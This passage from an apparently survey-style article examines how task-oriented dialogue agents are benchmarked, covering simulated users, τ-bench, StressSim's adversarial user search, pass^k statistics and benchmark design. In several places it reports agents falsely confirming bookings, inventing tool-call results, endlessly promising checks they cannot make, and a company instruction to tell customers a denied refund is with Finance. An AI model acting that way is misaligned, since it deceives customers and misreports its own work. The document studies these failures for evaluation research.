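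A customer who casually asks about dogs might therefore get an honest answer from a current model. But the tool failure in this test was visible to the models. In a restaurant booking, the search succeeds and the results don't mention dogs, so the model has to detect on its own that the information is missing.

The large effect of the instructions supports Kim and colleagues' view that pretending depends partly on how a system is designed. But Zhu and colleagues tested only failed tools, so their results don't show whether the form would also make models deny successes.

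A company's instructions can also make an assistant pretend. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which a customer wants a refund that the company's policy doesn't allow. The company has told the assistant never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance. Nobody has sent it there, so an assistant that follows the instruction leaves the customer waiting for a decision that nobody will make.

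## Simulated users that are too cooperative

A simulated user avoids policy mismatch because it responds to what the system has actually said. In most current tests, the simulated user is a language model. But developers train language models to be polite, clear and helpful, so these simulated users may be as easy to serve as the tourists in MultiWOZ.

### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created one of the best-known tests of this kind. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one airline task, a customer with a flight from Atlanta to Philadelphia wants the cheapest economy seat a day later. The test runs as follows:

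1. A language model reads the customer's instructions and writes the first message.
2. The agent, which is the system under test, replies or calls a tool, such as one that looks up a reservation or changes a flight. It also has to follow the company's written policy.
3. The two continue until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that a correct solution would produce. The agent passes only if they match.

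An agent that says it has changed a flight gets no credit unless the database has changed too. This check is much stricter than MultiWOZ's Success rate. It would still have missed UBAR's false confirmation of a booking nobody had asked for, because an unchanged database would have been correct.

The simulated customer also has standing instructions to give only the information that the current step needs and to put the request in its own words (reprinted in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025). These are sensible precautions against two of MultiWOZ's faults, but they do not make the simulated customer behave like a person.

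### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave τ-bench's tasks to 451 people, who chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models than with people, by as much as 14 points. The table compares people with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in the customer's role:

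| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give too much information at once. In one illustration, a simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, leaving the agent with nothing to ask, while a real one asks for help with a return "under Sarah". When something went wrong, people sometimes complained, whereas simulated customers often just offered another piece of information.

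In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. They compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups talked to partly different assistants, but that can hardly explain how they opened the conversation. People and simulated users were similar in some other ways, such as whether they explored one topic in depth or several at once.

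The people in both studies were carrying out assigned tasks. On the Pittsburgh bus line, recruits were more patient than real callers, so simulated users probably differ from real customers even more than these comparisons suggest.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, on τ-bench's shopping tasks, testing with simulated users overestimated the agent's success with real people on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. No single correction would therefore convert a score with simulated users into the score the agent would get with people.

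The result of the final database check can also differ from the customer's judgment. Zhou and colleagues report that people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They conclude that the check misses much of what users care about, which seems right for the conversations that passed. For those that failed, participants may sometimes have been wrong to call them successful, because an incorrect item number is easy to overlook. Some of the tasks also have known faults.

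### Training a model to act as a user

One remedy is to train the simulator on what real users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used about 344,000 public ChatGPT conversations to train a small model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model also learned when to end the conversation. It received only a general summary of what the user wanted, because a simulated user given every detail tends to repeat its instructions, as MultiWOZ's workers did.

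UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied in vocabulary as those of real users. On coding and maths problems, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% with a conventional simulated user to 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues conclude that models that are better assistants are worse at simulating users, and that the lower success rate is more realistic.

A lower score is more accurate only if people would also have had more trouble, and they may not have. Zhou and colleagues rated UserLM-8b and other simulated users from 0 to 100 on their similarity to people. The rating combined each simulated user's behaviour, the agent's success with it and its ratings of the agent. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and the best model 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.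 The agent did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following complicated instructions. The same weakness could explain part of the 17-point fall in coding and maths.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which paid workers got help from an assistant with maths or with writing a document, then rated the assistant. They used GPT-4o to simulate the users. Without a profile, it was too wordy and too polite. They gave it detailed profiles of how particular workers wrote and reacted, including how long their messages were and whether they asked for clarification. With the most useful parts of the profile, the correlation between ratings based on simulated conversations and ratings by people rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

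These profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulated ones were meant to match, so the method needs real users first. A company could use it to test a new version of an existing service, but would have no profiles for a service that nobody has used. In Dou and colleagues' data, when two workers took the same maths problem to the same assistant, only one of them reached the right answer in 35% of cases, which suggests that testing with one standard user is not enough.

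### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim and colleagues instead programmed particular kinds of difficult behaviour, which they chose from marketing research and logs of real conversations with language models:

- **Unavailable services:** The customer adds wishes that the agent has no tool for, such as a window seat on a train.
- **Tangential talk:** The customer brings up unrelated subjects and complains if the agent ignores them.
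- **Impatience:** The customer gets angry when the agent fails or takes too long, and stays sarcastic afterwards.
- **Incomplete messages:** The customer writes very briefly or sends a message before finishing it, such as "I want to res".

They rebuilt MultiWOZ as an environment with booking tools and selected 89 tasks that require bookings in more than one domain. The table gives the share of attempts that left the database in exactly the right state:

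| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangential | Impatient | Incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by at most 4.5 points with any one kind of uncooperative customer, while Qwen3 235B's fell by more than 20 with customers who went off on tangents. When customers wanted unavailable services, Qwen3 235B invented the results of tool calls about 1.1 times per conversation, compared with 0.3 times with cooperative customers. Every model apologised more to impatient customers. The apologies used up some of the 30 steps that Shim and colleagues allowed for each task, so the limit may explain part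 of the losses. Most of the gaps remained when they raised the limit to 50 steps for the two weakest models.

GPT-4.1 mini was less robust when simulated customers combined two kinds of behaviour. Its success rate fell to 76.1% when Shim and colleagues programmed customers to send both tangential and incomplete messages, compared with 87.6% when they only described these behaviours in the simulated user's instructions. Asking a language model to be difficult evidently produces a fairly mild customer. Human judges found the programmed customers more realistic than the instructed ones in about 70% of comparisons, though they did not compare either with real customers.

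In one printed conversation, a simulated customer asks for a hotel called Cityroomz and for the highest recorded score in golf. The agent describes the hotel and says it has no access to golf scores. The customer then falsely complains that the question "went completely unanswered". A real person might digress while booking a hotel, but few would keep complaining to a booking service about golf.

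In other ways these customers remain very cooperative. If one tries to leave before giving all the details in the user goal, the program adds the missing details to the message, and Shim and colleagues reran any conversation that still lacked some. They did this to make sure every task was solvable, but it means that even the angriest customer eventually provides everything the agent needs.

Shim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, only on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who wanted unavailable services. When the same amount of training data included all four kinds of difficult customer, success rose to 93.5% with cooperative customers and 85.7% with those who wanted unavailable services. The improvement may be smaller with real customers, since the same program generated the customers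 for training and testing.

### StressSim's search for difficult conversations

Four fixed behaviours may miss whatever a particular agent handles badly. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, present StressSim, a program that searches for a difficult way to pursue each user goal without changing the goal itself. Its simulated user has three parts, all of which use the language model GPT-5.4 nano:

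- A goal tracker divides the user goal into smaller goals and records the progress of each.
- A planner reads the conversation and the tracker's record, then decides what the next message should do. It chooses what information to give, what tone to take, whether to make a mistake and whether to end the conversation.
- A generator turns the plan into a message without seeing the rest of the conversation.

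The search changes only the planner's instructions. For each task, a language model writes several versions, such as one that tells the user to reveal details late. StressSim tries each version in a conversation with the agent, keeps the most effective ones, and has the language model revise them in light of what happened. It uses 20 conversations per task. If the task has $m$ parts, $S_j$ is 1 when the agent completes part $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 when the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise, the search tries to maximise

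$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta(1-C)$$

Sharma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5. A valid conversation in which the agent completes everything then scores −1, while an invalid one in which it completes nothing scores −5, so making the user incomprehensible does not raise the search's score.

Language models judge whether each conversation is valid. The user must have stated or confirmed every detail the agent needs before the agent supplies it, and must also sound natural, stay consistent, let the task progress, avoid excessive repetition and pursue the goal. These conditions rule out nonsense, but requiring consistency also excludes customers who change their minds about something they have said, unless the change is part of the goal.

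In one MultiWOZ conversation, the user books a table for six at the Lucky Star at 12:00 on Sunday. The user also needs a train on Monday, but asks only "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The agent, GPT-5.4 nano, takes this as a change to the restaurant booking and moves the table to Monday at 17:00. The agent is at fault for not asking what the user meant, though a human clerk might have been confused too.

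The user's next message is less believable. The agent has just said that the table is now booked for Monday, but the user only asks about the train again. A real customer would probably have objected, and the agent could then have restored the booking. The search has made this user harder to understand, but the user is still too polite or inattentive to complain.

### Passing once and passing every time

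Sharma and colleagues report two measures that τ-bench introduced or made popular in tests of this kind. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. The first measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, estimates the chance that all $k$ succeed. Sharma and colleagues used five attempts and set $k$ to 4:

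| Successes in five attempts | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a system succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, any choice of four attempts includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only one of the five possible choices leaves out the failure, so pass^4 is 1/5. Each metric's score for the whole test is its average over tasks.

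Pass@4 counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so an agent can score highly and still book the wrong day for a customer who tries once. Pass^4 is much stricter because all four attempts must succeed, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score only about 0.66. The ordinary success rate, pass@1, is closer to what a single customer experiences.

These are the results on 50 MultiWOZ tasks. "Emotional" and "fragmentary" correspond to Shim and colleagues' impatient customers and incomplete messages.

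| Simulated user | GPT-5.4 nano, pass^4 | Kimi K2.6, pass^4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, pass^4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, pass@4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.532 | 0.820 | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| Emotional | 0.512 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
| Fragmentary | 0.380 | 0.640 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Tangential | 0.448 | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.980 | 0.940 |
| StressSim | 0.168 | 0.384 | 0.620 | 0.980 | 0.856 |
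| Unavailable services | 0.044 | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.960 | 0.652 |

Gemini completed almost every task at least once with every type of simulated user. Fragmentary messages did not affect it, though they made the other two agents noticeably less reliable. Its pass^4 fell by almost a third with StressSim, and by more than four-fifths with the user who requested unavailable services. At most eight of the 50 tasks can have succeeded in all five conversations with the user who made those requests.

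With only 50 tasks, a pass^4 near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the differences between Gemini's first four rows could be chance, but the last two falls are much too large for that. Gemini's figures for the standard user are also slightly inconsistent. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, a pass^4 of 0.916 would require a pass@4 of at least 0.98, but the published figure is 0.944. This discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

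The scores come only from conversations that the language-model judge accepted. StressSim retried each task up to 15 times to collect five valid conversations. Two people checked the judge on 100 conversations, and it agreed with them on overall validity in 84% and 92% of cases. It was more likely to reject an acceptable conversation than to accept a bad one, which Sharma and colleagues consider the safer kind of mistake. Wrongly rejecting conversations doesn't weaken the claim that the agents failed with valid users, but it could hide other failures. If an agent ignores a request and the customer has to keep repeating it, the judge might reject the conversation for repetition, and the agent's mistake would then be left out of the scores.

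StressSim's scores also cannot be used to predict how often an agent will fail in service. The program searches for a bad case for each task, so Gemini's score of 0.620 estimates its performance with customers chosen to be difficult for it.

Different agents also struggle with different user behaviour. On τ-bench's shopping tasks, instructions that StressSim developed against GPT-5.4 nano lowered Gemini's pass^4 from 0.320 to 0.184 but made little difference to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions developed against GPT-5.6 Sol itself lowered its score from 0.296 to 0.112. A fixed list of awkward behaviour can therefore make a strong agent look more robust than it is. However, if each agent faces a user tailored to it, the agents no longer take the same test, and their scores depend partly on how well the search for difficult instructions went for each one.

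### Agent failure or altered task

The unavailable-service user lowered scores on MultiWOZ more than StressSim did, possibly because it changed the tasks. Sharma and colleagues write that it was clearly worse at preserving the goal, citing the share of conversations that were valid at the first attempt, which was 0.800 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.840 for Kimi. But for Gemini, whose pass^4 fell the most, the share was 0.980, higher than with the standard user. The scores also exclude invalid conversations. Users who failed to convey their goals therefore cannot explain Gemini's fall.

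In Shim and colleagues' design, the program adds three wishes to the user goal, to be included "if the agent is able to fulfill them". These wishes don't change the correct final database, so a good agent should say that it can't arrange a private dining room, but still book the table. In one of their printed conversations, the agent clearly fails to do this. It keeps promising to check on the private room and on ordering Beef Wellington in advance, which is a form of pretending, and it never produces a booking reference.

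Other cases are less clear, such as the added wish for a train with wheelchair access. An agent that cannot confirm the access passes if it books the train anyway, because the database then matches the answer key, but it may fail if it waits for the customer to decide. Waiting would be better for a customer who uses a wheelchair, so the added wish has changed the task without changing the answer key.

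Shim and colleagues counted 83 more errors by Qwen3 235B with this user than with the cooperative one. In 68 of those, the model failed to book anything in a domain. Endless checking and sensible caution would both produce that result, so the error counts do not show which is more common.

Results from other experiments are another reason not to read Gemini's 0.160 as a general measure of how it handles unsupported requests. On τ-bench, the same kind of user lowered Gemini's pass@1 by only 4.4 points on the shopping tasks and 0.8 on the airline tasks, compared with 28.8 on MultiWOZ. In Shim and colleagues' own MultiWOZ experiment, the much older GPT-4.1 mini lost only 3.4 points. Something in how Sharma and colleagues combined this user with MultiWOZ seems to have made the drop unusually large, perhaps the different model playing the customer or the low reasoning effort they set for the agents.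 To interpret the score, someone would have to read the failed conversations and count how often the agent booked the wrong thing, promised something it couldn't do, or reasonably held back.

### Follow-up requests in ToolTurns

A simulated user can also make a test harder by saying less. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) built 2,620 problems that open with a deliberately vague request. In one, the user has heard that "there's a big game coming up soon" and asks when it is. The simulated user knows this means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October, but reveals the details only when the agent asks. After the agent answers, the simulated user writes two follow-up requests.

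The best of nine agents resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues. Most of that difference comes from requiring all three to succeed, since three independent requests with a 69.6% chance each would all succeed about 34% of the time. Every agent also did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request.

This could mean that agents lose track as a conversation continues, or only that the follow-ups are harder. GPT-4o mini wrote the opening requests in advance, while Qwen3 32B wrote the follow-ups during the conversation, with instructions to be creative and build on the agent's answer. A fuller answer may therefore lead to a harder question. Gholami and colleagues could separate the two explanations by giving an agent some of the follow-ups as opening requests, with the necessary background included.

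They also added a step that checks the simulated user's messages for faults and rewrites the bad ones before the agent sees them. In a sample of 1,272 messages, it rewrote 536, and the rewrites had 41.2% fewer faults, as measured by a fixed set of rules. People preferred the new version in 63.3% of 120 pairs. But the step counts repeating an earlier message as a fault, and the real customers in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' appointment conversations sometimes did this.

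## What a realistic benchmark requires

A realistic test of a booking system should involve the people who would use it at both the start and the end, as in the four-step procedure of de Vries and colleagues. A benchmark that compares many systems also needs rules for sampling, scoring and repetition, and most of these rules involve a trade-off between realism and cost.

### The claim and the users

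The designers first have to state the claim that the score should support. For a hotel group's booking assistant, the claim might be that 85% of users get a room they want, or a correct explanation of why they can't have one, on the first attempt. This rules out joint goal accuracy as the main score, because the claim is about people, not turns. It also rules out pass@4, because the claim is about first attempts. A narrower claim, such as that the assistant records changes of date correctly, would take much less work to test, and fixed turns would be enough.

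Stating what a benchmark measures takes little effort, but designers often fail to connect that claim to their test. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it.

In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers often measure the same quality in different ways without defining it. The time a task takes, for example, can be used to measure efficiency or effectiveness. They advise choosing which quality to evaluate before choosing how to measure it. They also cite an argument that a system's worst conversations may be a better guide to it than the average, since a complete breakdown can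 make the system unusable. A hotel could therefore set a separate limit on false confirmations, since a target of 85% alone would allow them.

The designers then have to decide whose conversations to use. Existing customers have real needs, but a failed test can leave them without a room, so a human clerk has to stand by. People who are already planning a trip are safer to test with, but they are harder to find and won't make the same booking twice. Crowd workers with assigned goals are the cheapest, but they lose nothing by accepting the wrong room. They can help find faults, but the system's success rate with them would not support the claim about the hotel's customers.

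### Goals and frequencies from real use

The users' goals and the frequency of each kind of behaviour should come from records of what real customers have asked for. If the hotel already has a chat service, its logs are the obvious source. If it doesn't, the designers can record clerks answering real enquiries, which is slower and yields fewer conversations.

In *Taskmaster-1*, Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues (2019) doubt that data from a deployed system will lead to much better systems, because the data reflect the old system's limitations. For example, guests who have learned that the assistant can't handle group bookings will phone instead, so their requests won't appear in the chat logs. The records should therefore include calls and emails to the front desk, as well as chats that guests abandoned.

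A realistic benchmark also needs enough labelled conversations to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. With 1,000 conversations, the estimate for a behaviour that occurs in 5% of them has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. NatCS based its minimum shares on ten calls, which are far too few to estimate these frequencies.

Real records also contain personal details. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026), which draws on recorded calls to telecom companies, replaces phone and identity numbers with a marker. This protects customers but makes the conversations easier, because the system never has to follow a caller who reads out a number in pieces and corrects a digit. Using invented numbers in the same format would keep the conversations as difficult as the originals in this respect.

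### Sampling rare behaviour

Suppose that 5% of guests change their mind after settling a booking. A random sample of 1,000 dialogues would contain about 50 of these. If the system succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ independent dialogues, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate of 50%, the error is about 7 points for 50 dialogues and 2.5 points for 400:

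| Dialogues with the behaviour | Standard error | 95% range | Difference between two systems that the test would usually detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% | 28 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 45% to 55% | 10 points |

"Usually" here means with 80% probability, the standard target in such calculations. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing language models that automates these calculations. It also cites earlier work showing that test sets of ordinary size are often too small to detect the differences researchers report. Only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

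Finding 400 natural examples would mean searching about 8,000 conversations. The designers can then build a test of 1,000 dialogues in which 400 contain a late change of mind and 600 do not. But the test now has eight times as many of these changes as real use, so its plain average is misleading. Suppose that the system does as follows:

| Kind of dialogue | Share of real use | Dialogues in the test | Success |
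| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No late change | 95% | 600 | 90% |
| Late change | 5% | 400 | 50% |

The plain average is 74%. Weighting each kind by its share of real use, as in the earlier formula for success with real users, gives

$$\hat{S} = 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.88$$

The weighted total has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.95^2 \times \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{600} + 0.05^2 \times \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{400}} \approx 0.012$$

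or 1.2 points, compared with about 1.0 for a random sample of 1,000. The designers therefore lose a little precision in the total and get a much more precise score for late changes.

Evaluators should report the success rate for dialogues with late changes beside the total. If that rate fell from 50% to 30%, the total would fall by only one point, which is less than its standard error, even though one guest in 20 would get much worse service.

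Reweighting also lets evaluators choose the groups that give the most flattering result. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes safeguards from experiments on live recommendation systems. The analysts fix the groups before they see the results, reject any analysis in which a group has fewer than 50 users, and report the raw and weighted figures together. They also monitor group sizes, since changes can make old weights wrong. For example, a hotel might need new weights after it starts accepting dogs.

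Discarding invalid conversations can also bias a benchmark. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrites test questions in different styles, notes that the rewrites that pass its checks may over-represent easy questions. It therefore weights the results to match the original mix of difficulty. Simulated conversations need the same correction if complicated bookings fail the validity check more often than simple ones.

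Some failures are so rare that even a large random sample contains few of them. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) studies a classifier that is wrong in fewer than 0.5% of cases. When cases were sampled more heavily where errors seemed likely and then reweighted, 500 labelled cases were as informative as more than 3,000 random ones. A hotel could look for false confirmations the same way, for example by checking more of the chats where a guest asked about something the database doesn't cover.

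### Unsupported requests and live conversation

The test should include unsupported requests at their real frequency, or at a higher frequency with the scores reweighted to match. Designers can take these requests from logs of real conversations or create them by removing a tool or a database field. Removal is easy to automate and makes clear what the system can't do, but real users also ask for things that designers wouldn't think to remove. Including unsupported requests counters user familiarity bias and exposes systems that respond as if they could fulfil them.

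Someone has to decide the right outcome for each request. A guest bringing a dog needs to know whether the hotel allows dogs before booking, but a guest who only wonders whether it has a piano may be happy to book without knowing.

The conversation also has to be live to avoid policy mismatch, but real guests are expensive and can't repeat a conversation exactly. Simulated users are cheap, but instructions alone may not make them write like people. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search system averaged 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. Changing the instructions brought such averages closer to those of real users, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. Only further training of the model closed the gap.

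A company with enough records can base its simulated users on particular customers. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) starts from 72,296 profiles of people whom businesses had called. These profiles would be a poor guide to guests who write to a hotel, because those guests start the conversation themselves.

### Checking the booking and the explanation

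A check of the final database can't detect a false answer about dogs, so the test also has to check what the system told the guest.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, show how badly checking only the database can go wrong. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow one, so the database should stay unchanged. A program that returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. A hotel test with many unsupported requests would have the same flaw if it didn't require an explanation.

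τ-bench does check some of what the agent says. Seshadri and colleagues describe how it searches the replies for required pieces of text. But a search for "free parking" would also accept "there is no free parking", and Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass some tasks by pasting in the whole database. A person or a language model can judge the meaning instead. People cost more, and a language model needs testing against human judgments first.

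Zhu and colleagues recommend that the database check accept every final state a successful agent could produce, and that it also cover records that should not have changed. If two hotels suit the guest, the check should accept a booking at either but not at both. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 business tasks, builds this in by specifying each workflow's intended and prohibited effects and the point at which the agent should stop.

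In a live service, evaluators can also check what happens after the chat. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, recorded whether customers came back with the same issue within three days. This is probably better evidence than the share of chats passed to a human, which many companies use. As Braggaar and colleagues note, customers who give up and leave aren't counted as passed on, so losing them can make a chatbot look effective. Some of these customers won't come back within three days either, so the hotel should also ask a sample of guests what happened.

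### Repeated trials

Running each task several times, as pass^k requires, shows how consistently a system succeeds. The cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

Repeats don't replace additional tasks, however. Miller separates the error that comes from the choice of tasks from the error that comes from chance in each attempt. With $n$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)}$$

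where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the tasks' true success rates and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance between attempts at the same task. In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so these variances are 1/12 and 1/6.

| Design | Conversations | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tasks, one attempt each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 tasks, eight attempts each | 400 | 4.6 points |
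| 400 tasks, one attempt each | 400 | 2.5 points |

Even unlimited attempts at the same 50 tasks would leave an error of 4.1 points. Treating the eight attempts at each task as independent would give an error of 2.5 points, which is far too low.

Systems being compared should also attempt the same tasks. With 400 tasks per system and success rates near 50%, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 3.5 points if they attempt different tasks. If they attempt the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

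### Comparing simulated users with people

A test with simulated users supports a claim about people only if its designers have compared the simulated users with real ones. Among the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* is a good model for such a comparison because it varied only whether the customers were simulated or human.

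Other researchers can reuse such conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests its simulated users against 483 of them, keeping the same model as the agent. The human replies suit only that agent, so a hotel that replaced its system would need to collect new replies.

Comparing success rates alone can miss faults in the simulated users. *TRACER* (2026) also compares the length of the conversations and, within groups of customers, the share who leave their contact details. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones on eight dimensions, including what the messages do and the state of the user. It finds that simulated users struggle to reproduce the friction that real users cause, which could make test results too optimistic.

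But these measures may also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users and tested whether four existing evaluation methods would detect them. The faults included approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal and stopping too early. Two methods detected six faults, one detected five and one detected none. No method detected when a simulated user favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. One method's best measure almost always gave higher marks to groups of simulated users who approved broken work than to normal groups.

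Zhou and colleagues then built a method that detected all ten faults. It compares how agents rank and how users behave as a group, and checks whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. They designed both the faults and the method, and a fault counted as detected if it showed up in any one measure, so detecting all ten is less impressive than it sounds. Early stopping even made their simulated users look more realistic as a group, because these users normally wrote more messages than real people.

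They also tested six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and none was best on all three levels. People in these sessions were building things such as web apps and games, so someone designing a hotel-booking benchmark could reuse the method but not the results. Planting a few known faults takes little effort, and a designer whose checks miss them has no reason to trust a high realism score from those checks.

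### Difficult users and invalid tests

A task is valid if a competent clerk, who sees only the guest's messages and the booking system, could reach an outcome that the answer key accepts. A simulated guest who gives the arrival date only when asked makes the task harder but still valid. If the guest never gives the date but the key requires a booking for 12 May, the task is invalid because no clerk could pass.

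*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) avoids many invalid tests by defining 14 customer behaviours that leave the details and the correct outcome unchanged. One customer gives a wrong date and corrects it in the next message. Others at first refuse to give a detail, ask to skip a required step, or keep asking for a human. Even in "goal change", the customer just opens with an unrelated request and moves on to the real one by the third message.

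This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out guests who change their plans. A benchmark that includes them must update its answer key as the conversation changes. If the guest drops the second night, the correct booking is for one night. If the guest leaves without booking because the system says the hotel is full, the system may have done nothing wrong, but it has failed if the hotel had rooms.

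Validity conditions such as StressSim's can screen the simulated messages. A human clerk should also attempt a sample of the tasks, especially those that every system fails. If the clerk fails too, the task or its answer key is probably wrong. Benchmark designers should also run a program that does nothing and check that it passes no tasks.

### New names and private tasks

To avoid entity bias, each release of a new benchmark needs hotels, streets and guests that do not appear in earlier data. A program can easily generate these. But a model trained on the old dialogues may also have memorised how they unfold, so some of the tasks have to be new and private too. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private. They found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that models have already been trained on it.

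Keeping a benchmark secret makes its errors harder to find. Zhu and colleagues were able to find τ-bench's flaws because its tasks and scoring code were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code and a sample of the tasks, and let an outside auditor inspect the rest. The designers also have to replace the private tasks from time to time, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to that company.

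### Taskmaster-1 and the Action-Based Conversations Dataset

Two earlier datasets changed parts of MultiWOZ's method. Taskmaster-1 has 13,215 dialogues about tasks such as booking cinema tickets or a restaurant table. In 5,507 of them, a worker spoke to what they believed was a digital assistant, but a trained person was typing the replies. In the other 7,708, one worker wrote both sides.

*Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,042 live chats between customers and agents of an invented online shop. The agents had to follow company policy, which sometimes meant refusing a request or checking the customer's identity before granting it.

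| | MultiWOZ | Taskmaster-1, two people | Taskmaster-1, one writer | Action-Based Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's instructions | Full list of requirements | Choose a film and a city, for example | The same, after looking up the details | A short description of the problem |
| Person giving the replies | A different worker each turn | One trained assistant | The user | One trained agent |
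| Turns per dialogue | 13.5 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Words or word-like units per turn | 13.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 9.2 |

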